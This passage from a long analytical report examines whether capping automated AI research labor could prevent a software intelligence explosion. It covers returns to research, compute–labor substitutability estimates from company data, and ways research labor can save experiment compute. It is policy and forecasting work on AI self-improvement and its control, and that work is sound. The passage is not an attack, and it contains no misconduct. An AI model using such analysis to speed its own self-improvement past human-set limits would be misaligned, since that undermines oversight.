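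But those estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra experiments that compute allowed. To account for this, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2. In that range, self-improvement could either fizzle out or lead to an explosion.

Software progress can be fast even if r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be close to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together. A cap on automated research labor could therefore still slow progress even if r is below 1.

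### What the simulations found

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how far such a loop would go with no growth in compute. The simulations begin with the scenario from Forethought's interviews, in which AI provides 900 times as much research labor. They draw the main parameters from wide ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
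|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress, at recent rates, before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Their median for r started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They raised it to about 4 because better training also makes models more capable and because companies keep improving models after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because there would be no new compute for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy improvements that come with each new scale of hardware. A final cut to 1.2 reflects their view that returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. Several of these steps are little more than informed guesses, and the first two cuts, both due to fixed hardware, reduce the estimate by more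 than half.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. A "year of progress" includes the recent yearly gains from both compute and software. They assume each contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

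To fit three years of AI progress into one, software progress has to average six times its earlier pace. The median immediate speed-up of eight times is therefore enough without any further acceleration, as long as progress does not slow much afterward. Fitting ten years into one requires progress to keep accelerating for a long time, with software still far from its limits.

The timing of a cap therefore matters. If it freezes labor only after the immediate speed-up, software would still double about 11 times in the first year at the median values, compared with 4 times at the earlier pace. But three years of overall progress takes 24 doublings, so even this late cap would prevent the outcome that occurs in most of the simulations. If an earlier cap held labor at ten times its previous level, the immediate speed-up would be about 2x instead of 8x.

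All of these results depend on the simulations' assumption that σ is exactly 1. If σ were well below 1, r would fall as labor outgrew experiment compute, there would be less progress, and a cap would have less effect. The wide range for the immediate speed-up allows for some compute bottlenecks at the start, but not for a bottleneck that tightens as labor grows.

### How long it takes to go round the loop

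Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that equations like Whitfill and Wu's make infinite growth look too easy because they let each improvement feed back into research immediately. Each pass through the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can take three months or more.

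Companies could use part of each algorithmic gain to make training runs shorter. In the Forethought simulations, doing this hardly changes the results. But shorter runs can't remove every delay, and Ord expects very fast growth to end when companies can no longer reduce the generation time.

He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If the rate of improvement is A × log(A), for example, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Such growth doesn't meet the mathematical definition of an explosion, but it would leave society little time to react. A cap that prevented it could matter enormously, so the conditions in Whitfill and Wu's table shouldn't be the only test of whether a cap is worthwhile.

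### Tasks that only people can do

The equations so far assume that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead assumes that some tasks remain human-only, although their share shrinks as AI improves. In this model, progress can keep accelerating only if both capability (the share of tasks AI can do) and efficiency (how much work each chip does on those tasks) improve quickly enough.

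If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do still limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same automated labor over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Both do in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion because the inputs are too uncertain. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

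His model helps explain how a cap that reserves tasks for people would work. Suppose people must always do a tenth of the research tasks. At his central value for how easily one task replaces another (an elasticity of 0.61), even unlimited automated labor could raise research output to only about 370 times what the human staff would produce alone. Reserving half the tasks would lower the maximum to about 6 times. Both caps would prevent an explosion in the model, but the first would still allow an enormous speed-up before the human tasks became a severe constraint.

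Tadepalli suggests targeting efficiency. A policy that kept its returns at or below 1 would prevent an explosion in the model however quickly capability improved, and at his central estimate this means reducing them by only about 6%. But the 95% range for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the necessary reduction could be zero or more than half. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so it can show how a cap on returns would affect the supply of research labor, but not whether a shortage of chips would make the extra labor useless.

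### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues treat the loop as a chain in which research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Multiplying the strengths of these links shows whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their rough estimate, the loop sustains itself if one more point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

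On those numbers, a cap introduced in September 2026, when the paper came out, would have removed only a speed-up, not an explosion. But the 9% is an average over a period in which the models were becoming much more useful for research, so the figure for the end of that period may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the company found the extra labor valuable.

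Shortages of other inputs could weaken the loop later. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some parts of AI development. For example, if two necessary processes each use half the compute, improving one until it needs almost no compute only doubles overall efficiency. Further progress then depends on the process that AI has not improved. In that case, a cap on automated research labor would prevent a speedup that would have ended anyway.

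Training compute could have the same effect. Some past algorithms helped large models much more than small ones, and if the next ones also need larger training runs to be useful, extra labor will achieve little without more chips. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. A company that didn't expect more would have good reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, and automated researchers could help.

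Data is another possible limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate attempts and learn from the ones that work, so labor can partly replace the missing data by building new exercises and automatic tests. Biology often needs laboratory results, which are slow to produce. A labor cap would therefore probably have more effect in fields where a computer can check the answers.

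### A fixed cap when compute keeps growing

Assuming that compute stays fixed is useful for testing whether software alone could drive an explosion, but companies are still buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or about tenfold every two years.

Return to the loose cap at σ = 0.5, where labor would be 100 times today's level without the cap and 10 times with it. Suppose experiment compute grows as fast as the world's chips:

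| Experiment compute (multiple of today's) | Approximate date | Research effort without the cap | Research effort with the cap | Uncapped ÷ capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 10 | In 2 years | 18.2 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | In 4 years | 100 | 18.2 | 5.5 |

At first the cap has little effect because experiments are the bottleneck. With 100 times the compute, labor is the bottleneck instead, and the same cap cuts research effort by more than 80%. The example understates the change because some of the new chips would run more automated researchers if nothing prevented it. The penalty for parallel work would reduce the effect on the speed of progress but would not reverse the trend.

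Under Cobb-Douglas, the cap reduces effort by a factor of 3.2 at every level of compute. At σ = 2.58, the factor falls from 7.7 to 2.2 over the same four years, because abundant compute makes up for the missing labor. So the cap eventually has the most effect when compute and labor are strong complements, which is the case where it looked least useful at first. Someone who believes they are strong complements can consistently call a cap irrelevant today, but can't keep doing so as experiment compute grows.

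If the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, a cap on automated research labor that was harmless at first would stay harmless as long as research compute and the largest training runs grow at the same rate. A company could then run no more of these experiments than before.

AI progress can also pay for its own compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration, about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for greater chip production alone.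 A cap that covered only AI software research would leave the two hardware loops running, and the extra chips would make the capped labor scarcer relative to compute.

Better algorithms can increase the supply of experiments without new chips. For example, if they let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, a test of that size would take very little compute. Whitfill and Wu leave this effect out of their basic equation. Including it means replacing K with A × K, which changes their result for complements. Labor and effective experiment compute then grow together, so neither becomes a bottleneck, and progress explodes if φ + λ is above 1, even with σ below 1. A cap on labor would restore the much stricter condition that φ exceed 1, so it could prevent an explosion.

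With σ above 1, the same change makes a labor cap less powerful. If φ + λ is also above 1, reducing the compute needed per experiment could drive an explosion even with labor held constant. That conclusion relies on compute replacing nearly all research labor, which is hard to believe. The reduction also helps less if experiments must keep pace with the newest models. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, better algorithms increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. If labor and compute are complements, there is again no explosion for a labor cap to prevent unless φ is above 1.

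## Estimates of substitutability from economic and company data

In the loose-cap example, the cap slowed research by a factor of 1.09 at σ = 0.5 and by a factor of 7.7 at σ = 2.58. Estimates close to 0.5 come from data on American factories, and the estimate of 2.58 comes from data on the spending of four AI companies. Another approach assumes that σ is 1 and uses company budgets only to estimate the weights on compute and labor.

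### Borrowed estimates from manufacturing

Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used data on individual plants to estimate how easily US manufacturers replace labor with capital, such as machines and buildings. When relative prices change, each plant changes its mix of workers and machines, and production shifts between plants that rely more on one or the other. They combined both responses into an elasticity of substitution, which had stayed at about 0.7 since 1970. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) gave a range of 0.5–0.7 and found a slight decline over time.

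Epoch AI applied the elasticity of 0.7 to AI research, in an argument that Davidson quotes in his note for Forethought. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, but reasoned that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. It argued that at 0.7, self-improvement would die out before software became ten times more efficient. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI got this result, so he reconstructed it from the low speed ceiling that an elasticity of 0.7 implies.

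Davidson objects on several statistical grounds to using such figures for AI research. Most estimates cover short periods in which a company has more workers but the same equipment. Longer-run estimates tend to be higher, and Cobb-Douglas, where σ is 1, describes long-run growth well. He cites a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones that companies can do little with a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix. Oberfield and Raval separate responses to prices from changes in technology, so their 0.7 leaves out this kind of invention. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because they would need time on the same chips to test the new methods.

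A bigger problem is that the ratio of labor to capital often varies by a factor of only about two in the data behind such estimates, while a labor cap could change the ratio of research labor to compute by a factor of ten or a hundred. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range, and Davidson notes that economists use it because it is mathematically convenient, not because the data favor it. This is a good reason to distrust the value of 0.7, but it doesn't make a higher value any more likely.

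According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labor in the wider economy. He takes his own value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and varies it from 0 to 0.83. In his simulations, learning the true value would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. His elasticity is between research tasks, so this result doesn't show that the elasticity between labor and compute is unimportant.

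### Inferring σ from what AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from AI companies themselves. They assume that a company wants to get a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, the company buys more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more. With a CES production function, the relationship is:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

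K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. On a graph of the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of the price ratio, σ is the slope. For example, suppose wages double relative to the price of compute:

| σ | Compute per employee | Spending on compute relative to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | × 0.5 |
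| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |
| 1 | × 2 | no change |
| 2.58 | × 6 | × 3 |

When staff become more expensive relative to compute, a company spends a growing share of its budget on staff if compute and labor are complements, because staff are hard to replace with compute. If they are substitutes, the share going to compute grows.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind. Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where those exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is based on rental prices for the chips each company was probably using. Training compute is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the models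 each company released in a year. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did no research labor before 2025. Their regression compares each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result.

The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. Its standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the same allowance. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

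### Why the same data give opposite answers

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive. For instance, if the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes ten times bigger, an experiment using 1% of that run's compute costs five times as much.

The companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on compute and a shrinking share on staff. The theory predicts this for substitutes if raw compute is the input that matters, since it was getting cheaper, and for complements if experiments are, since they were getting more expensive. Spending data alone can't show whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements, because the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

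One statistical result favors the near-frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, but it reduces σ from 2.58 to about zero. When Whitfill and Wu first posted their results online, they said they would choose the near-frontier version for this reason if they had to pick one. They also called the reasoning far from airtight, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong. In the later paper, they say only that the right choice is not obvious. A commenter who agreed with their explanation of the two results pointed out that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, which weakens the case for strong complements.

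### The assumption about research compute

The research compute estimates are the least reliable part of the dataset. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was one third of training compute for every company in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The reported figures seem to be $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI warns that it is unclear what this split means.

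Epoch AI's own breakdown for the same year gives a very different ratio. It estimates that, of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute, about $500 million went to the final training runs of models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. On these figures, research compute was about nine times training compute, rather than a third of it.

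A commenter noticed that, on Whitfill and Wu's numbers, OpenAI's research compute would have cost only about $30 million, when the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that a constant error would not bias their estimates. If research compute had always been 27 times what they assumed, the line on the graph would be higher but its slope would be the same. They added that such a large discrepancy should still make people less certain of the estimates.

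The main threat to the estimate is that the ratio of training compute to research compute may have changed over time. With a fixed ratio, research compute is measured as training compute divided by three, so the σ of 2.58 describes how training compute per employee grew as compute got cheaper. Companies had other reasons to train bigger models, such as evidence that scale improved them and investors willing to pay for it. If training compute grew for those reasons while compute was getting cheaper, the estimate of σ is too high.

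The fixed ratio is an even bigger problem for the near-frontier estimate. It makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Davidson argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has instead fallen significantly over the past ten years. Training compute also appears on both sides of the near-frontier regression equation, so it is not very reassuring that the regression explains 98% of the variation in the data.

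### Other checks and objections

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Version | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
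| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wage levels | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

If researchers became more productive, their wages and their use of compute could both rise even if companies weren't responding to prices. The version with local wage levels uses general wages in a city, which are unlikely to have this problem, and the results hardly change. The near-frontier estimates are all close to zero or negative. The raw-compute estimates are less stable. The one for 2020 onward covers the years most like the present, and its margin of error includes values well below 1.

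An estimate of 0.89 makes compute and labor mild complements rather than substitutes, though Whitfill and Wu call all of these results qualitatively similar. The figure seems to come from another exchange with commenters. One commenter pointed out that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu agreed that, if so, compute had been getting cheaper faster than they had assumed. They redid the estimate assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, and got 0.89.

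The correction looks incomplete, however. Better algorithms lower the price of effective compute, but they also increase the amount of it that a company has, and the equation the authors posted changes only the price. With A for the efficiency of algorithms, the full version is:

ln(AK/H) = σ × ln(Aw/r) + constant

The posted equation has K/H on the left-hand side. If prices and compute per employee followed steady trends, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 imply that the full correction would give a σ of roughly 1.5. The loose cap would slow research by a factor of about 2.5 if σ is 0.89 and nearly 6 if σ is 1.5.

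Another commenter doubted the method's assumption that AI companies buy compute and labor in the cheapest proportions. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, and doubling its chips by only 1.18. Under Cobb-Douglas, the company should then spend about 2.5 times as much on staff as on research compute. The commenter put the actual ratio at 0.28, a ninefold discrepancy. Whitfill and Wu's best figure, 0.7 for OpenAI in 2024, would reduce the discrepancy to about 3.5-fold.

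They accepted the general point, though. Growing quickly has costs that don't show up in wages, and big buyers may get discounts on chips. If these costs and discounts changed over the decade, they would bias σ. The commenter also suggested that companies may buy compute to earn revenue from customers, or to have it ready for automated researchers later. Those purchases would be weak evidence of how well compute replaces today's staff.

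The authors also agreed that σ might change. If it fell below 1 as research labor grew, self-improvement could accelerate for a while and then fizzle. Data from years when people did nearly all the research can't show whether that would happen.

### Reading the weights from spending

Ho and Whitfill do not estimate σ. They assume a Cobb-Douglas production function, which sets σ to 1, and infer the exponents from a company's spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so 1% more of each would have cost $7 million for staff and $10 million for compute. If OpenAI split its spending optimally, an extra dollar on either would have brought the same gain, so 1% more compute would have brought 10/7 the gain of 1% more staff. If doubling both inputs also doubles research effort, the exponents must add up to 1, which makes them about 0.59 for compute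 and 0.41 for labor.

In a second estimate, Ho and Whitfill count only research staff, include stock-based pay, and cover a broader range of research spending. This raises compute's share to about 75%. They use the average of the two estimates, which is two thirds.

Cunningham and colleagues prove that spending shares equal elasticities for any production function with constant returns to scale, as long as the company minimizes its costs. If it doesn't, the shares still indicate what the company believes its inputs are worth. The shares describe only the current mix of inputs, so they can help in choosing α but provide no evidence that σ is 1.

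With an exponent of one third on labor and no growth in compute, doubling research labor raises research effort by only 26%. Doubling research effort takes three doublings of labor, so the effective returns to research fall to a third. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates drop from 1.2 to 1.9 down to about 0.4 to 0.6, well below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate.

They also estimated the returns from growth rates at AI companies since late 2022. In natural logarithms, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. The returns are the growth in efficiency divided by the weighted growth in inputs:

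1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

With compute fixed, this falls to 0.32.

The next table repeats this calculation with other proposed weights. The last column shows how much the loose cap would slow research under Cobb-Douglas.

| Source of the weights | Compute | Labor | Returns of 1.2–1.9, with compute fixed | Slowdown from the loose cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter's guess about Anthropic, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.85–1.35 | 5.1 |
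| Greenblatt's suggestion | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.66–1.05 | 3.5 |
| Davidson's equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60–0.95 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's salaries and research compute | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.49–0.78 | 2.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill's central value | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40–0.63 | 2.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill's adjusted value | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30–0.48 | 1.8 |

A higher weight on labor makes self-improvement more likely to accelerate and a cap more effective. Someone who thinks compute dominates research should therefore worry less about an explosion and expect less from a cap. But even with the highest weight on compute in the table, the loose cap cuts the speed of research by almost half.

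These estimates of the returns to research effort may be too low. AI companies also use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so total research effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the companies alone. If less growth in effort produced the same progress, the returns would be higher. But they would have to be above 3 to stay above 1 after a threefold cut. This is possible but unlikely, since the top of Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is 3.21, according to Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates.

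The spending shares are uncertain. If all $5 billion of OpenAI's research and development compute counted as research compute, compute's share would be 88% with the same $700 million in salaries, though this figure is too high because it leaves out stock compensation. The shares also predate a rough tripling of OpenAI's compute budget in 2026, reported by Epoch AI. Some of the new money will pay for automated researchers, whose inference compute should count as labor, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on it.

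### Experiments that could measure σ

In a September 2026 paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu called their earlier findings on substitutability "inconclusive". Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labor and experiment compute. This would remove the main weakness of the historical data, in which prices, budgets and training runs all changed together. Because such an experiment would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

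Doubling is probably too small a change to measure σ from. With equal weights, doubling labor alone raises research effort by a factor of 1.33 at σ = 0.5, 1.41 at σ = 1 and 1.47 at σ = 2.58. Managers' guesses are very unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish these. A survey might still reveal the weights, or show that labor and compute are nearly perfect complements, since extra labor alone would then add almost nothing. With 100 times the labor, the factors are 2, 10 and 35, which even a rough experiment could distinguish. A company could run such an experiment by giving a team 100 times as many automated researchers, which it can't do with people.

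Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, which would show whether small experiments can replace large ones. But testing this at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which few organizations can afford.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomized experiment of this kind, but the tools for one exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment that charges an AI research agent for the resources it uses and stops its work when the budget runs out, even in the middle of a training run. The agent decides how much to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them. Researchers could measure how much extra resources help a given agent by changing only the budget.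 To estimate σ, they would also have to vary the amount of research labor separately.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared AI coding agents that chose how much of their compute budget to use. Runs that used more compute tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs after holding the agent and model fixed. The study warns that more compute may not have caused the higher scores, since an agent whose search is going well may keep going. In 95 runs, the agents used less than a quarter of their budget but still ran all 40 of the experiments that counted, because they chose methods that needed less compute. Agents can therefore run as many experiments with much less compute, but the study doesn't show whether they learn as much from them.

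## How research labor can save experiment compute, and where it cannot

Agents that run the same number of experiments on a quarter of the compute have saved something only if they learn as much from them. Most ways of replacing compute with labor depend on that condition. Researchers can pick better ideas to test, design more informative tests, stop failing runs early, or run smaller ones. They can also write faster code or work on parts of the system that need few tests. The effect of a cap on research labor depends on how much compute these methods save and on whether the results of small tests hold for large models.

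### Choosing which ideas to test

Many promising ideas fail, and a researcher who can predict which ones will fail saves the compute needed to test them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured how well people and AI systems do this. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and recorded which idea did better on a set of benchmarks. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search older papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's original training data ended. The trained model picked the better idea 77% of the time, while models without this training did no better than chance.

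Wen and colleagues also asked 25 experts to judge 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, with five experts per pair. The experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about chance, while the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. Published ideas may be easier to judge than those a company is still considering, so the researchers also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas, where its accuracy was 63.6%.

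If a team tests only one idea from each pair, a model that picks the better idea 77% of the time lets the team find as many of the better ideas as it would by choosing at random, with 35% fewer tests. At 63.6% accuracy, the team needs 21% fewer. These savings are modest. Screening hundreds of ideas for the best few could save much more, but accuracy on pairs doesn't show how well a model would do that. Screening can take little compute. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models with only 8 billion parameters for the same task, using 11,488 pairs.

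Anthropic has tested a related skill, choosing the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the increase is more informative than either percentage alone. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, rated the research taste of Claude Mythos above that of any earlier model but below that of an average researcher, "maybe at Anthropic". A cap that left the choice of experiments to people would therefore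 have held Anthropic back only a little at that point, though it would hold it back more as the models' judgment improves.

### Learning more from each run

Moskovitz's team runs experiments to reduce uncertainty before Anthropic commits compute to a large training run. The design of such experiments can matter a lot, as a well-known mistake shows. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published rules for dividing a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that these rules used too little text and published better ones, known as Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that for a typical notable model of 2023, the new rules gave the same performance with 3.7 times less compute.

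Later studies traced the mistake to three causes: OpenAI's test models were too small, the researchers left some parameters out of the count, and they used the same warm-up period at the start of training for models of every size. Only the first came from a lack of compute. More careful work on the same small runs could have caught the other two, so labor alone could probably have achieved part of the 3.7-fold saving two years earlier.

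Companies don't publish how much they save by stopping runs early, but an example shows the potential. Suppose a team has 16 ideas, and a full test of each would occupy all its chips for a day. Testing every idea fully would take 16 days. The team could instead run each test for three hours and drop the worse half, run the remaining eight for another three hours and drop half again, run the last four to the halfway point, and finish only the best two. This would take five days. Barnett expects researchers to stop more runs early if compute becomes scarce. The saving is real only if early results predict final ones, since an idea that shows little improvement at first but finishes well would be among the first dropped.

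Smaller tests save compute in a similar way. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a program called autoresearch, which made about 700 attempts overnight to speed up the training of a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Twenty attempts worked, and they cut the training time by 11%. The gains also held on a model with twice as many layers, but a company usually has to extrapolate much further than that.

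### Making the same chips do more

Research labor replaces compute most directly by making code faster. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The company's paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up an important piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Optimizing this code took days of automated experiments, where similar work used to take experts weeks. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which frees an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

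These percentages are small, but Google has so much hardware that 0.7% of it would be a large research cluster. Speeding up one piece of code can save only the time that code takes. Code that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, so the 1% cut in total training time means that this code took up only about 5% of the total. Even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. To save much more, automated researchers would have to speed up many other pieces, and they couldn't use more than 100% of each chip's capacity. If a company's training runs already use 40% of that capacity, for example, better use of the hardware can speed them up by at most 2.5 times.

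Less polished code leaves more room for researchers to save compute. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Inside Google, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The faster search saved a lot of labor, but it doesn't show how much compute the new rules saved.

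Researchers can often test whether new code is faster without a full training run. If it is mathematically equivalent to the old code, the trained model will be the same, so a few training steps are enough to measure the speed. Nine of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied needed negligible computation for this reason, though some still needed many chips for a short time. The experiments for ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory across chips, used hardware with about the capacity of 50 H100s, the Nvidia chips that companies used to train many of the leading models of 2024.

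### Data, tools and scaffolding

Better training data may have contributed more to pretraining progress than better model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Reaching the same score took 12 times less compute with the 2025 data than with the 2019 data, but only 3.7 times less with the 2025 recipe than with the 2019 recipe. The two gains were mostly independent.

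Much of the data work consisted of filtering web pages more cleverly. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by trying a filter, training a small model on the result, measuring the model and then trying another filter. Each trial uses some compute, but writing the filters and inspecting the text are labor, so a labor cap could slow this work considerably. However, most of the collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, and researchers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far.

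Researchers can also improve a finished model's scaffolding, the software around it that gives it tools, splits up its tasks and checks its answers. This needs inference compute for testing but no new training run. In his note for Forethought, Davidson argues that such options make the CES formula with complements too pessimistic. If only some routes to better AI need large experiments, researchers can switch to the others.

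The argument works only if researchers can make enough progress through routes that need little compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a mixed example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the improvement is equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, but these models need much more compute to run. Training after pretraining also used to take relatively little compute, but Barnett warned in 2025 that this might not last as companies put more into reinforcement learning. A route that needs little compute at first can need much more once researchers have made the easy improvements.

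### Improvements that small tests misjudge

All the methods that rely on small tests share a weakness, because an improvement can help a large model much more or much less than a small one. Researchers measure the size of an improvement with the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10. The gain can depend on scale, though many forecasts treat it as a fixed number.

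A new training method's gain is the compute the old method uses, C, divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same error. If the error that training can still remove falls as compute to the power −p with the old method and −q with the new one, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − p/q), so it grows with scale whenever q is larger than p. If p/q is 0.75, the gain grows tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in C. A team that judged methods by a small test alone would then reject one that needed twice as much compute as the old method in that test, even though it would break even in a run 16 times larger and need one-fifth as much compute in a run 10,000 times larger.

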